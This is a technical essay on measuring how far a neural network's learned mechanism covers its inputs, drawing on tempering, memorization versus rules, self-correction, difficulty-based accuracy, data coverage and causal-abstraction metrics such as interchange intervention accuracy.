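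Tempering measures efficiency in a trained network by adding noise. A sampling algorithm makes many small changes to the parameters, partly in the direction that lowers the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and partly at random. If it runs long enough, it visits each parameter setting with a frequency proportional to e^(−*L*/*t*), where *L* is the loss at that setting and *t* is a chosen temperature.

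A short calculation shows why inefficient circuits disappear first. Take a circuit of complexity *m* that lowers the loss by *g*. Settings that contain it are rarer by a factor of about e^(−*m*), but the algorithm visits each of them more often by a factor of e^(*g*/*t*). The circuit therefore tends to survive if *g*/*t* is greater than *m*, which is the same as

*g*/*m* > *t*.

The left-hand side is the circuit's efficiency. As the temperature rises, it exceeds the efficiency of more and more circuits, starting with the least efficient. The calculation assumes that how much a circuit lowers the loss doesn't depend on which other circuits are present.

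*Memorization-generalization in practice*, another of Vaintrob's posts, predicts that as the temperature rises, the measured learning coefficient will stay flat for a while and then jump when all the circuits at one level of efficiency are gone. A long flat stretch means that circuits at that level account for much of the network's performance. Vaintrob also predicts that an interpretability experiment will stop working on the noisy network if it depends on a circuit that the noise has removed. This would be a useful check on claims about mechanisms, because an experimenter could make the prediction before looking inside the network.

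A reader of the post objected that changing the temperature is equivalent to multiplying the loss by a constant, which does not affect the learning coefficient. This is true of the coefficient as singular learning theory defines it, in the limit where the permitted loss shrinks to zero. Vaintrob uses the same name for a similar quantity that is measured at a particular temperature and can change with it. He says earlier work looked at only one temperature, just above the point where memorized examples disappear. A measurement there gives the efficiency of the least efficient circuit that is still better than memorization, and reveals little about the other circuits.

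Addition modulo *p* is the best test of these ideas so far. A memorized sum covers one of the *p*² pairs of numbers, while a rotation circuit covers all of them. If the circuit has to store something about each of the *p* numbers, its size grows in proportion to *p*, and its efficiency is about 1/*p*, compared with 1/*p*² for a memorized sum. With *p* = 97, the circuit takes about as much space as 97 memorized sums, which would cover about 1% of the 9,409 pairs. Leaving aside constant factors, the general method is the smaller program at almost any tolerance worth considering, whereas no method dominates in this way on the prefix task.

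Vaintrob expects training to produce memorized sums first, because each is small, and tempering to remove them first, because each is inefficient. He reports that his experiments with Panickssery showed both this order and the predicted efficiencies. He also cites several experiments on linear regression that agree with the theory. His diagrams for other tasks, including the prefix task, are predictions that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested.

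He calls the whole picture a cartoon, and it fails in some respects even for modular addition. If networks simply learned the smallest circuits first, a large enough network would memorize all its training data and never find the rotation method. The general circuits also tend to appear at around the same time instead of one by one. Efficiency seems to be a better predictor of what survives noise than of the course of training.

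### Limits of the curve

In practice, investigators estimate error from a sample, which can make memorization look far better than it is. Suppose the sample is a million random strings from the prefix task with *n* = 100. A level-3 prefix covers one string in a million, so storing it improves the score on the sample about as much as memorizing a single string. Prefixes at level 4 and higher do worse, since most of them don't occur in the sample. About 80,000 of the strings are exceptions from level 3 or higher. A program that stored the 101 shorter prefixes and memorized those 80,000 strings would score perfectly on the sample but get 8% of new strings wrong. The sample would make zero error appear to require storing about 80,000 items instead of a billion billion.

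The curve also describes the programs that exist, and training may not be able to find them. In the parity problem, for example, the input might be 100 random bits, and the task is to determine whether an odd number of ten particular bits are 1. A short program can do this perfectly by counting the 1s among those ten. But a program that ignores even one of the ten is right exactly half the time, so a learner that has identified nine positions gets no sign that it is close, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100. Vaintrob points out that the efficient solution to parity dominates the curve, yet training by gradient descent, which improves a network by many small adjustments, cannot find it in a practical time as the problem grows. A network's failure to learn a general algorithm is therefore weak evidence that every such algorithm is complicated.

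The same problem arises in less extreme tasks. Vaintrob cites work on functions that are sums of products of several inputs, where a network learns a long product much faster if it has already learned a shorter product contained in it. Two tasks can therefore have identical diagrams of circuit efficiency but need very different amounts of training.

The most serious problem for interpretability is that circuits may not be separable. If one circuit uses the output of another, removing the earlier one disables both, so it makes little sense to assign each its own share of the improvement. Vaintrob expects the curve for a large language model would combine millions of overlapping behaviours, so even regular and irregular verbs would not produce a visible bend. He hopes tempering will help separate these behaviours, but does not claim to have shown that it can.

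### Learning the rule and the exceptions

Memorizing whole strings was useless in the prefix example because the same ten-letter string would almost never come up again, but real exceptions often do. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) cites work by Vitaly Feldman showing that memorizing a few rare or atypical examples can improve performance on new inputs.

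Suppose that 1,000 irregular verbs each make up one in 10,000 of the verbs in French text, so that together they account for 10%. In a training sample of 10,000 verbs, each irregular verb appears once on average, but about 37% of them do not appear at all and another 37% appear exactly once. A learner that knows the regular rule and stores every irregular form it meets will get about 3.7% of verbs in new text wrong. If it instead ignores forms it has seen only once, in case they are misprints, it will get about 7.4% wrong. A learner cannot tell a rare verb from a misprint after seeing it once, but storing a misprint does little harm because that misprint is unlikely to recur.

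Farné and colleagues study a mathematical model of this situation. Each input is a long list of random numbers. A fixed rule labels most training examples +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. The rest are "facts", whose labels are random. The learner gets no indication of which examples are facts. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the random labels of the facts it was trained on.

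A simple linear classifier cannot do both well. Kernel ridge regression can. It predicts a label by combining the labels of the training examples, with a fixed function, the kernel, that measures how similar they are to the new input. For this problem, all that matters about a kernel is the strength μ₁ of its linear part, which captures the rule, and the strength μ⋆ of the remaining part, which can store individual labels. If *q* is the share of facts, the best balance is

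(μ⋆/μ₁)² = π / (2(1 − *q*)²) − 1.

This gives about 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 5.28 when half are. With more facts, the part of the kernel that stores them has to be stronger, but the balance doesn't depend on the number of training examples. At this balance, a learner with almost no regularization (a penalty on large weights) recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as kernel ridge regression ever can on this task.

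The error on new inputs can still be high. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples for each number in the input, the lowest error is 20.8%, while the best possible method of any kind would get 20.1%. More data widens this gap. Once there is a lot of data, quadrupling it halves the error of kernel ridge regression but would divide the error of the best possible method by four. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that faster rate and still remember the facts. The result also depends on the loss function used in training. With the hinge loss, another common choice, no kernel both recalls the facts perfectly and reaches the lowest error that the method can achieve on the rule.

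They found a similar pattern in photographs. The rule was to distinguish cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels given to 1,228 pictures of cars, out of 6,144 training images. They trained a four-layer network, froze everything except its final step, and refitted that step with different amounts of regularization. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still labeled every car correctly. A two-layer network still had to give up some recall of the car labels to do its best on new cats and dogs. The test was fairly easy, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs. Irregular verbs look much like regular ones, so it may be harder for a network to separate those exceptions from the rule.

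The tolerance determines whether a network needs to store the facts. Suppose that 10% of the inputs in use are facts of this kind. A network that has learned only the rule will get half of these right by chance, so it will be wrong on 5% of all inputs. The rule alone is enough if the tolerance is above 5%. If the tolerance is lower, the network also has to store at least some of the facts, and finding them in its parameters is not evidence that it failed to learn the rule.

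### Tasks where the tolerance hardly matters

For some tasks, a simple procedure can turn a program that is usually right into one that is almost always right. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced this method, which they called self-correction, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993). Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains it briefly.

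Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo *p* and is wrong on 5% of the *p*² pairs, with equal weight on each pair. To find *x* + *y*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose *r* and *s* at random from the numbers 0 to *p* − 1.
2. Use P to compute *r* + *s* and (*x* − *r*) + (*y* − *s*).
3. Add the two results modulo *p*.
4. Do this 15 times, with new random numbers each time, and take the majority answer.

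If both results in step 2 are right, their total is *x* + *y*, because *r* and *s* cancel. Whatever *x* and *y* are, the pair (*r*, *s*) is equally likely to be any of the *p*² pairs, and so is the pair (*x* − *r*, *y* − *s*). P therefore has a 5% chance of being wrong on each, and the chance that it is wrong on at least one is at most 10%. The majority can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 trials are. If each trial independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability of this is

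Σ C(15, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(15−*j*), summed from *j* = 8 to 15,

where C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* trials out of 15. The sum is about 0.000034, or 3.4 in 100,000.

This limit applies to every pair, including those P always gets wrong, so it holds under any distribution of future inputs, even one made up entirely of P's worst cases. The original 5%, however, has to be an average over equally likely pairs. P's error rate must also be below 25% to guarantee that the chance of a wrong trial is below one half. The child who never learned to carry is wrong on 45% of sums modulo 100, which is too many for this guarantee.

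Where self-correction works, the precision–complexity curve is nearly flat over a wide range if programs may use random numbers. Reducing the error from 20% to one in a million takes only a few extra lines to choose the random numbers and count the votes, although the program then takes much longer to run. But only the combined program becomes more accurate, and a network that gets 5% of sums wrong still gets 5% wrong when used alone. The method would work equally well on a printed table of sums in which 5% of the entries were misprints, so the combined program's high accuracy is not evidence that P contains a rule.

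Warmbrand requires the correcting procedure to be different from a program that simply computes the answer, but in the case of addition, step 3 is itself an addition modulo *p*. Anyone who can carry out that step doesn't need P. Multiplication is a better example because one can correct P without multiplying. One can split *x* into random parts *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* into *y*₁ + *y*₂, use P to multiply each part of *x* by each part of *y*, and add the four results. If P is wrong on at most one pair in 16, all four products are right at least three times in four. With 139 rounds, the majority answer is wrong at most once in 100,000.

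The method depends on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for any input can be easily computed from the answers for random inputs. Modular exponentiation and the multiplication of matrices or polynomials over finite fields have this property. The prefix task does not, because the exceptional prefixes are random and the answers for other strings give no information about whether a particular string begins with one. Irregular verbs lack it too, since nobody can work out the forms of *aller* from those of randomly chosen verbs. Such exceptions make a small error tolerance hard to meet.

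An investigator can also check the error on tasks with this kind of structure without an answer key. For multiplication by *y* modulo *R*, one can test whether P's results for *x*₁ and *x*₂ add up to its result for *x*₁ + *x*₂. A program that always outputs zero would pass, so a second test checks that increasing *x* by 1 increases the result by *y*. Warmbrand gives a version that very probably passes any program with an error of at most 1 in 864 and fails any program with an error of at least 1 in 16. Programs with errors in between may pass or fail. A test that uses random samples always leaves some gap like this, so an investigator who sets a tolerance of 5% should also decide how far above or below 5% a network's error has to be before she wants a reliable verdict.

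An unusual choice of distribution can also make the tolerance irrelevant. Levin, Li and Vitányi showed this for a distribution that gives an input more weight the shorter the program needed to print it. Suppose a fast program makes mistakes on inputs of length *n*. A program that takes up little more space than the number *n* itself can print the first input of that length on which the fast program fails, so that input has a weight of at least about 1/*n*². If the fast program's total error is below 1/*n*³, it cannot fail on any sufficiently long input, so a tolerance of 1/*n*³ is in effect zero. The argument works for any yes-or-no task that some program can solve, however slowly, but no program can calculate the weights exactly.

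## Measuring coverage from behaviour and training data

After fixing the domain, distribution and tolerance, an investigator can start measuring coverage. The easiest measurements use only the network's answers and, if available, its training data.

### Accuracy by difficulty

High average accuracy can hide a region of inputs where a network nearly always fails, as Kim and No show in *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026). They trained small masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, to add two 32-digit numbers. The hard part is a carry chain, a run of columns in which the two digits add up to 9. A carry that enters the run passes through every column, so the digit at the far end depends on digits many columns away.

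The table compares a network trained in the standard way with one whose training gave extra weight to digits it already predicted well.

| Sums tested | Standard training | Extra weight on easy digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sums | 100% | 99.9% |
| Carry chain of 4 or more | 99.8% | 91.4% |
| 12 or more | 99.6% | 61.8% |
| 20 or more | 98.4% | 46.2% |
| 28 or more | 99.2% | 2.6% |

No random test would reveal the failure in the last row, because only about one 32-digit sum in 2 billion billion billion has a chain that long. Because long chains are rare, a rule that uses only the few preceding columns can also seem reliable. The chance that *w* given columns all add up to 9 is 10^(−*w*), so a rule that uses the five preceding columns gets at least 99.97% of random 32-digit sums right. If the rule treated the carry as zero unless those columns produced one, it would also get about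 half of the sums with long chains right. The second network's score of 2.6% is much worse, so it must be making other mistakes too.

Language models seem to use rules of this sort. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that a rule that looks just one column ahead closely approximates how the Mistral and Gemma model families add. The rule gets the first digit of the answer right for 97% of sums of two numbers, but for only 88% of sums of four, where a carry can be as large as 3.

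Kim and No knew where to look because they knew the column method. Investigators without such knowledge usually group sums by length, which can miss a lot. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models from 2025 a hundred sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 did significantly better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. Averages over blocks of ten lengths would have hidden this pattern.

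A search for hidden groups can also find none. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a small Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 93% on sums of three three-digit terms to 56% on sums of six six-digit terms. Within the hardest group, accuracy varied little with the proportion of additions or several other features, staying between 55% and 63%. This is some evidence that the group is uniform, but only for the features that were checked.

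Accuracy also depends on the order in which a network fills in the digits of its answer. A third network in Kim and No's study got 90.8% of the sums with the longest chains right when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and all of them when it had to work from right to left. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), however, writing the answer from right to left cut one model's accuracy from 81.6% to 22.7%. The column method produces digits in that order, so the drop would be surprising if the model used that method, though the unfamiliar format may have caused it.

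### How evenly success is spread

Two networks with the same average can fail in very different ways. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore use two numbers, one for how far up a scale of difficulty a system gets and one for how consistently it solves everything below that point. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of items of difficulty *h* that it gets right. Its capability is the area under this curve:

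Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

To find out where the successes lie, they also compute *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard items. The spread and the generality are then

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality = 1/*S*.

If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, *M* is Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality infinite. Here are three imaginary networks on a scale from 0 to 10:

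| Network | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right up to 5, always wrong above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Right half the time at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Always wrong up to 5, always right above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. The two programs solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series that followed other patterns, as one would expect of a heuristic. An average score would not have revealed this pattern of results.

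High generality in this sense means that an item's difficulty is a good guide to whether the system will get it right. A system can have high generality without having a general algorithm. For example, a printed table of all sums up to two digits has infinite generality if difficulty is the number of digits, because it is always right up to two digits and has no entries beyond that.

The result also depends on how one measures difficulty. If difficulty is the number of digits, with one unit for each extra digit, the accuracy of the child who never learned to carry falls gradually from 100% to 55%, 30% and so on. Her spread is about 1.6 and her generality about 0.6. If difficulty is the number of carries, she gets every sum without a carry right and every other sum wrong, so her generality is infinite. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they compared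 419 programs for classifying irises. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under another.

One response is to use several scales at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks on 18 kinds of demand and draws a separate curve for each. The resulting profile of a language model's abilities doesn't depend on how other models perform.

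### What the training data cover

A network may do well on new inputs because they differ from its training examples only in ways that the data show to be harmless. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition.

Imagine a machine with three dials. The first two dials together set a hidden state, and the hidden state and the third dial determine the colour of a light. A learner sees only the dials and the light, and has the following record:

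| First two dials | Third dial at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | red | blue | ? | ? |
| CD | red | ? | green | ? |
| EF | ? | ? | green | white |

AB and CD both give red when the third dial is at 1, so the learner might guess that they are interchangeable. AB should then give green when the third dial is at 3, as CD does. CD and EF also give the same colour at the one position they share. The learner can therefore treat all three pairs as interchangeable and infer that AB gives white at 4, as EF does, even though AB and EF have no position in common. The learner can fill all six blanks this way.

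Chang and colleagues call two fragments of input functionally *k*-equivalent if they occur in at least *k* shared contexts in the data and give the same output in every one. They define a substitution graph, which has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. An input is in the *k*-coverage of the data if a chain of lines connects it to a training example. For *k* = 1, the record above covers all twelve combinations in the table. For *k* = 2, it covers only the six the learner has seen, because no two rows share two known positions. If the learner also saw that CD at 2 gives blue, AB and CD would be equivalent at *k* = 2, and AB at 3 would be covered. A pair of settings that never appears in the record, such as GH, is outside coverage for every *k*.

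This measure counts more inputs as covered than the training examples alone, but it still depends only on the data. To see how it relates to what a network learns, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks on a task with the same structure as the machine. Each position could hold any of 50 tokens, and random tables determined the hidden state and the output. The in-domain test items were new combinations whose two steps had each occurred somewhere in training.

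With 5,000 training examples, the data covered every in-domain test item at *k* = 1, but coverage does not guarantee that a network trained on the data will get an item right. Chang and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 examples and grouped the test items by the largest *k* at which the data covered them. The network reached high accuracy sooner on items covered at a larger *k*, and its accuracy on items covered only at a small *k* still lagged after very long training. With 50 tokens, networks generalized fully only at about 20,000 examples.

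A single coincidence is weak evidence, so it is reasonable that the network gives it little weight. With 5,000 examples, each pair of first tokens appears with about three different third tokens. About 34 other pairs lead to the same hidden state, and each has roughly a one-in-five chance of sharing a third token with it, which gives about seven correct links. About 1,700 pairs lead to other hidden states. Each has roughly a one-in-seven chance of sharing a third token, and the outputs then agree by accident one time in 50, which adds about five false links. So about two links in five are wrong at *k* = 1, compared with about one in a hundred at *k* = 2. An input can be covered at *k* = 1 by chains that lead to different answers, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge in their proofs that a prediction inside coverage need not be correct.

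If a learner relies on such substitutions, the number of examples it needs should grow roughly as *n* to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*, where *n* is the number of tokens. The measured exponent was 2.26, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2. The exponent changed little, from 2.13 to 2.28, between networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. This is good evidence that, on this task, the data limited the networks more than their size did.

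On items outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance. No learner could have done better, because every such item depends on an entry in a random table that training gave no information about. Since this result follows from the design of the task and doesn't show a limit specific to neural networks, the results inside coverage are more informative.

Some tasks are hard to cover even with plenty of data. One example is computing (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × *x*₂. The pairs 1, 5 and 2, 4 both add up to 6, but they are not interchangeable because the next step multiplies by 5 in one case and by 4 in the other. Chang and colleagues use the term path ambiguity for cases like this, where one input affects the output by two routes. Here, the data can show two pairs to be equivalent only if they have the same *x*₂. On a random task of this kind, networks did not generalize fully even when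 trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations, and a network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. One network eventually reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its hidden state had a separate representation for each value of *x*₂. Training networks to write out the intermediate result helped but did not remove the problem.

### Consistency scores for single examples

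Natural images and verbs don't come with a neat structure of steps. For such data, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, had earlier proposed a measure of how well the rest of the data supports a single example. For an input *x* with label *y*, the consistency profile is

*C*ₙ(*x*, *y*) = Pr[a network trained on *n* random examples, without (*x*, *y*), answers *y*].

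The consistency score is the average of this over different values of *n*. The past tense of a regular English verb should have a high score, since the network can infer the ending "-ed" from a few other verbs. "Went" should score close to zero however many other verbs the network has seen.

Measuring the profile directly for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead chose nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of each size, and tested each network on all the images it had not seen. Most images fell between the extremes of regular and exceptional, as expected if the difference is one of degree. The lowest-scoring images were often mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a bottle lying on its side. For some, accuracy was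 below chance and fell further with more training data, much as children start to say "goed" once they have learned the rule for the past tense.

The score describes how a training method treats an example, averaged over many networks, but it does not show how any one network reaches its answer. An image of a truck can score highly because the networks have learned a broad rule about trucks or because the training data contain several nearly identical trucks.

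### New combinations and new functions

Chang and colleagues change the inputs but not the task. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) also changes the task. The networks receive a string of letters and a list of instructions, such as "sort the letters, then keep only the vowels", and have to produce the resulting string. The test lists never occurred in training.

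Some of these lists arrange the steps in a new way but give the same results as a trained list. For example, "keep only the vowels, then sort" always gives the same result as "sort, then keep only the vowels". Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and count two lists as equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in it. A network that has learned what one list does can get the other right without carrying out its steps. To measure how far a test allows this, they calculate the share of test lists that are equivalent to at least one trained list.

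"Direct" models learned only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the intermediate outputs. Most were small three-layer networks trained on 100,000 examples. In the cleanest experiment, the instructions were six random letter substitutions, each replacing every letter with another, and no two orders gave the same overall substitution. On new orders, direct models scored exactly 0%, even with only two instructions, while step-by-step models were almost perfect.

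Adding an instruction that does nothing made the direct models almost perfect too. This empty instruction can go in any of seven places in a list of six substitutions, which makes groups of seven equivalent lists. If a random 80% of all lists are used for training, the chance that none of a test list's six equivalents is in the training data is 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. The direct models needed four or five lists from a group in their training data to get the others right. They had evidently learned to ignore the empty instruction, which is a much narrower generalization than learning to apply substitutions in any order.

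A second set of instructions consisted of ordinary operations on strings, such as sorting, removing duplicates and finding the most frequent letter. Direct models scored 0.4% when no test list had an equivalent in training and 78% when all of them did. If only having an equivalent mattered, the models should have scored about 39% when half the test lists had one. They scored 10%, so the share of lists with an equivalent predicts accuracy poorly between the extremes. This may be partly because small groups provide too few training examples.

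For these operations, equivalence is often only partial, so Pruthi and colleagues had to decide how often two outputs must match for two lists to count as equivalent. They set the threshold at 1% of 1,000 random strings, and also tried higher ones:

| Outputs must match on at least | Accuracy, no equivalents in training | Accuracy, all have equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
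| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The threshold plays the same role as the error tolerance ε. With a 95% threshold, a list that matches a trained one on 94% of strings counts as new, yet a network could get 94% of its outputs right by applying the trained list instead. So whether a function counts as new depends on which inputs are compared and how many mismatches are allowed.

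The string operations alone would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Lists in the same group often end with the same instructions, so keeping whole groups out of training also changes which instructions the network sees in which places. Pruthi and colleagues show that this matters in its own right. They measure module coverage, which is how closely the positions and neighbours of each instruction in training match those in the test, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

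Σ *P*_test(*t*) log(*P*_test(*t*) / *P*_train(*t*)), summed over the instructions *t*.

They average this over all positions in the list, and make a similar calculation for pairs of adjacent instructions. Suppose "sort" comes first in 90% of training lists and "filter" in the other 10%, but each comes first in half of the test lists. The divergence for the first position is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If "filter" never came first in training, the divergence would be infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as the average divergence across positions rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. The more biased training sets also contained fewer distinct lists, as few as 50 instead of 360. For the string operations, controlling for the number of distinct lists reduced the effect but did not remove it. The letter substitutions do not have this problem in the first experiment,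 because the split there was random.

Pruthi and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B, a much larger pretrained model, on predicting the output of computer programs. They chose nine functions from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, each with six different implementations. After further training on data that included four of the six, the model did substantially better on the other two. When the data included none, it improved only slightly. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not just recognizing the names. The researchers could not control other differences between the programs, and they do not claim that the equivalence of the implementations was the only cause.

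They conclude that "unseen" should have a functional meaning. A combination is usually called unseen in a syntactic sense, meaning that its exact sequence never occurred in training, but in the functional sense it is unseen only if it maps inputs to outputs in a way that no trained combination does. The functional sense is a better standard for testing whether a network can carry out instructions one after another, because a network that merely recognizes old functions in new forms will fail the test. It is less useful for a single fixed task such as addition, where a new pair of numbers is never a new function.

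A network receives its instructions as part of the input, so two lists of equal length that always give the same output in the same contexts are interchangeable fragments. The definition of functional *k*-equivalence extends naturally to them. Pruthi and colleagues nevertheless present their idea as distinct from that of Chang and colleagues, because it compares tasks instead of fragments of data.

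### Success outside coverage

A network that runs a general algorithm also succeeds inside coverage, so success there does not show that the network relies on substitution. Coverage does limit how much substitution can explain. If a network gets 80% of the domain right and the data cover 60%, the inputs it gets right outside coverage make up at least 20% of the domain. Lucky guesses may account for some of these, but the rest need an explanation other than substitution.

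Chang and colleagues suggest two ways a network could answer questions that were not in its training data, though they don't regard the list as complete. The network may have learned a property of an operation, such as that the order of two numbers does not matter in addition, which would let it answer 7 + 12 after seeing only 12 + 7. Or it may reuse one operation in several places, as the column method reuses the same single-digit sums in every column. Behaviour can help to identify which explanation is right. If accuracy on reversed pairs falls to chance when an investigator replaces addition with a random table in which order matters, the network was probably relying on the order not mattering. But a network that sorts the two numbers first and one that stores each sum in both orders could give the same right answers.

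Llama 3 8B improved on a few functions even when the training data included no other implementation of them. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the data may have contained equivalent functions they had not noticed. This is plausible, since programs with different names can have nearly the same structure. However, if every success on a new function counts as evidence of a hidden equivalent, no result could show that a network had done more than recognize old functions. The suggestion can be tested by searching the training data for the equivalents, removing them and retraining the model.

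## Measuring how many inputs one mechanism explains

Researchers can use behaviour and training data to learn how far a network's success extends, but not whether a single procedure produces all of it. They test this with interchange interventions, measuring how many inputs there are for which a proposed procedure describes the network's internal workings.

Call the input that the network is processing the base, *b*, and the input that supplies the substituted state the source, *s*. Let N(*b*, *s*) be the network's output after the swap, and A(*b*, *s*) the output that the causal model predicts. Over *n* such pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

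IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[N(*b*, *s*) = A(*b*, *s*)],

where each term is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

IIA is therefore an average over pairs of inputs, and it depends on how researchers choose the pairs. Suppose a causal model of two-digit addition has a variable for whether the units column produces a carry, and researchers look for this variable in a part of the network that has no effect on the answer. Swapping that part never changes the answer. If the network adds correctly, its answer still matches the causal model's prediction whenever the base and the source have the same carry value. With random digits, the units column produces a carry in 45% of sums, so two random sums have the same carry value with probability 0.45² + 0.55², and the idle part scores 50.5%. It scores zero if the researchers test only pairs with different carry values.

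Two networks can also have the same IIA even though the causal model describes very different shares of their inputs. Suppose each has an IIA of 81% over 1,000 inputs. In the first network, 100 of the inputs are faulty, and a swap succeeds only if neither of its two inputs is one of them (0.9² = 0.81). The causal model then describes the other 900 inputs perfectly. In the second, every swap has an independent 19% chance of failing, and the largest group of inputs within which all swaps succeed would probably contain only about 20. Pîslar and colleagues raise this problem for a causal model with an IIA of 70%, which could be mostly right or completely misleading.

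Early work on causal abstraction avoided the ambiguity by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. The size of that set measures a mechanism's coverage directly, but a single failed swap disqualifies a set. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's worst-case score for approximate abstraction is just as strict when outputs can only match or not match, because one failure gives the worst possible score.

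### Dividing the inputs among several causal models

Pîslar and colleagues tolerate some failures and let different causal models describe different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without error. Each of their causal models describes a stage that the network might have reached by a given layer. In one, the intermediate value P is X, which has not yet been added to anything. In another, P is X + Y, and only Z remains to be added. Similar models cover the other numbers and pairs.

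To find P in a layer, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the layer's coordinates until swapping a fixed number of the rotated coordinates changes the network's outputs as the causal model predicts. The search could find X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every causal model with a real intermediate step predicted the effects of some swaps correctly but not others.

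One causal model fits every layer perfectly. It sets P to X + Y + Z and outputs P. Any network that adds correctly will fit it, because overwriting everything that determines the answer simply produces the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, since it makes no claim about how the network adds. They define the strength of a combination of causal models as

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

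This is the coverage of a set of mechanisms when every input has equal weight. For another distribution D, one would add up the inputs' weights instead of counting the inputs.

To assign the inputs, Pîslar and colleagues draw an evaluation graph for each causal model. Each input is a point, and the line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one, and 0 if they succeed in neither. The average weight within a group of inputs is the causal model's IIA on that group. The researchers choose a faithfulness threshold λ, the lowest IIA they will accept, and then proceed greedily:

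1. For each causal model, rank the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Give the largest group to its causal model and remove those inputs.
4. Repeat until no causal model can take any more, and leave the rest to the trivial model.

Here is an invented case with five inputs, A to E, and two causal models, one that adds X and Y first and one that adds Y and Z first.

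| Pair | Weight if X + Y comes first | Weight if Y + Z comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 |
| A, D | 1 | 0 |
| A, E | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, E | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, E | 0 | 0.5 |
| D, E | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 1, the X + Y model can take A, B and C, because all three pairs of these inputs have a weight of 1. Adding D would lower the average weight to 5/6. The larger group goes first, which leaves D and E, the only inputs the Y + Z model can take. The X + Y model has a strength of 60% and the Y + Z model has a strength of 40%, so together they reach 100%.

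At λ = 0.8, the X + Y model can also take D. E then has no partner to swap with, so it goes to the trivial model, and the strength is 80%. At λ = 0.6, the X + Y model takes all five inputs, because its average over the ten pairs is exactly 0.6. The same network therefore has two procedures at λ = 1 and one at λ = 0.6.

The strength falls to 80% in between because the greedy method always takes the largest group first, so at λ = 0.8 it never considers the division it found at λ = 1. That division also satisfies the looser threshold and covers every input. The method's results are therefore a lower limit on how much a set of causal models can explain.

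### One procedure or several

In the real network, Pîslar and colleagues applied this method to layer 7, using all 1,000 sums. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combinations of models covered more inputs than any of their members did alone. One such combination joined the model in which P is X with the model in which P is X + Y. At λ = 0.8, the advantage disappeared.

A network may have only one way of adding even if it takes two causal models to describe it. "X is still separate" and "X and Y are already summed" are stages of the same calculation, so the network could have got further by layer 7 on some inputs than on others. To show that it adds in different ways, one would have to trace each group of inputs through several layers.

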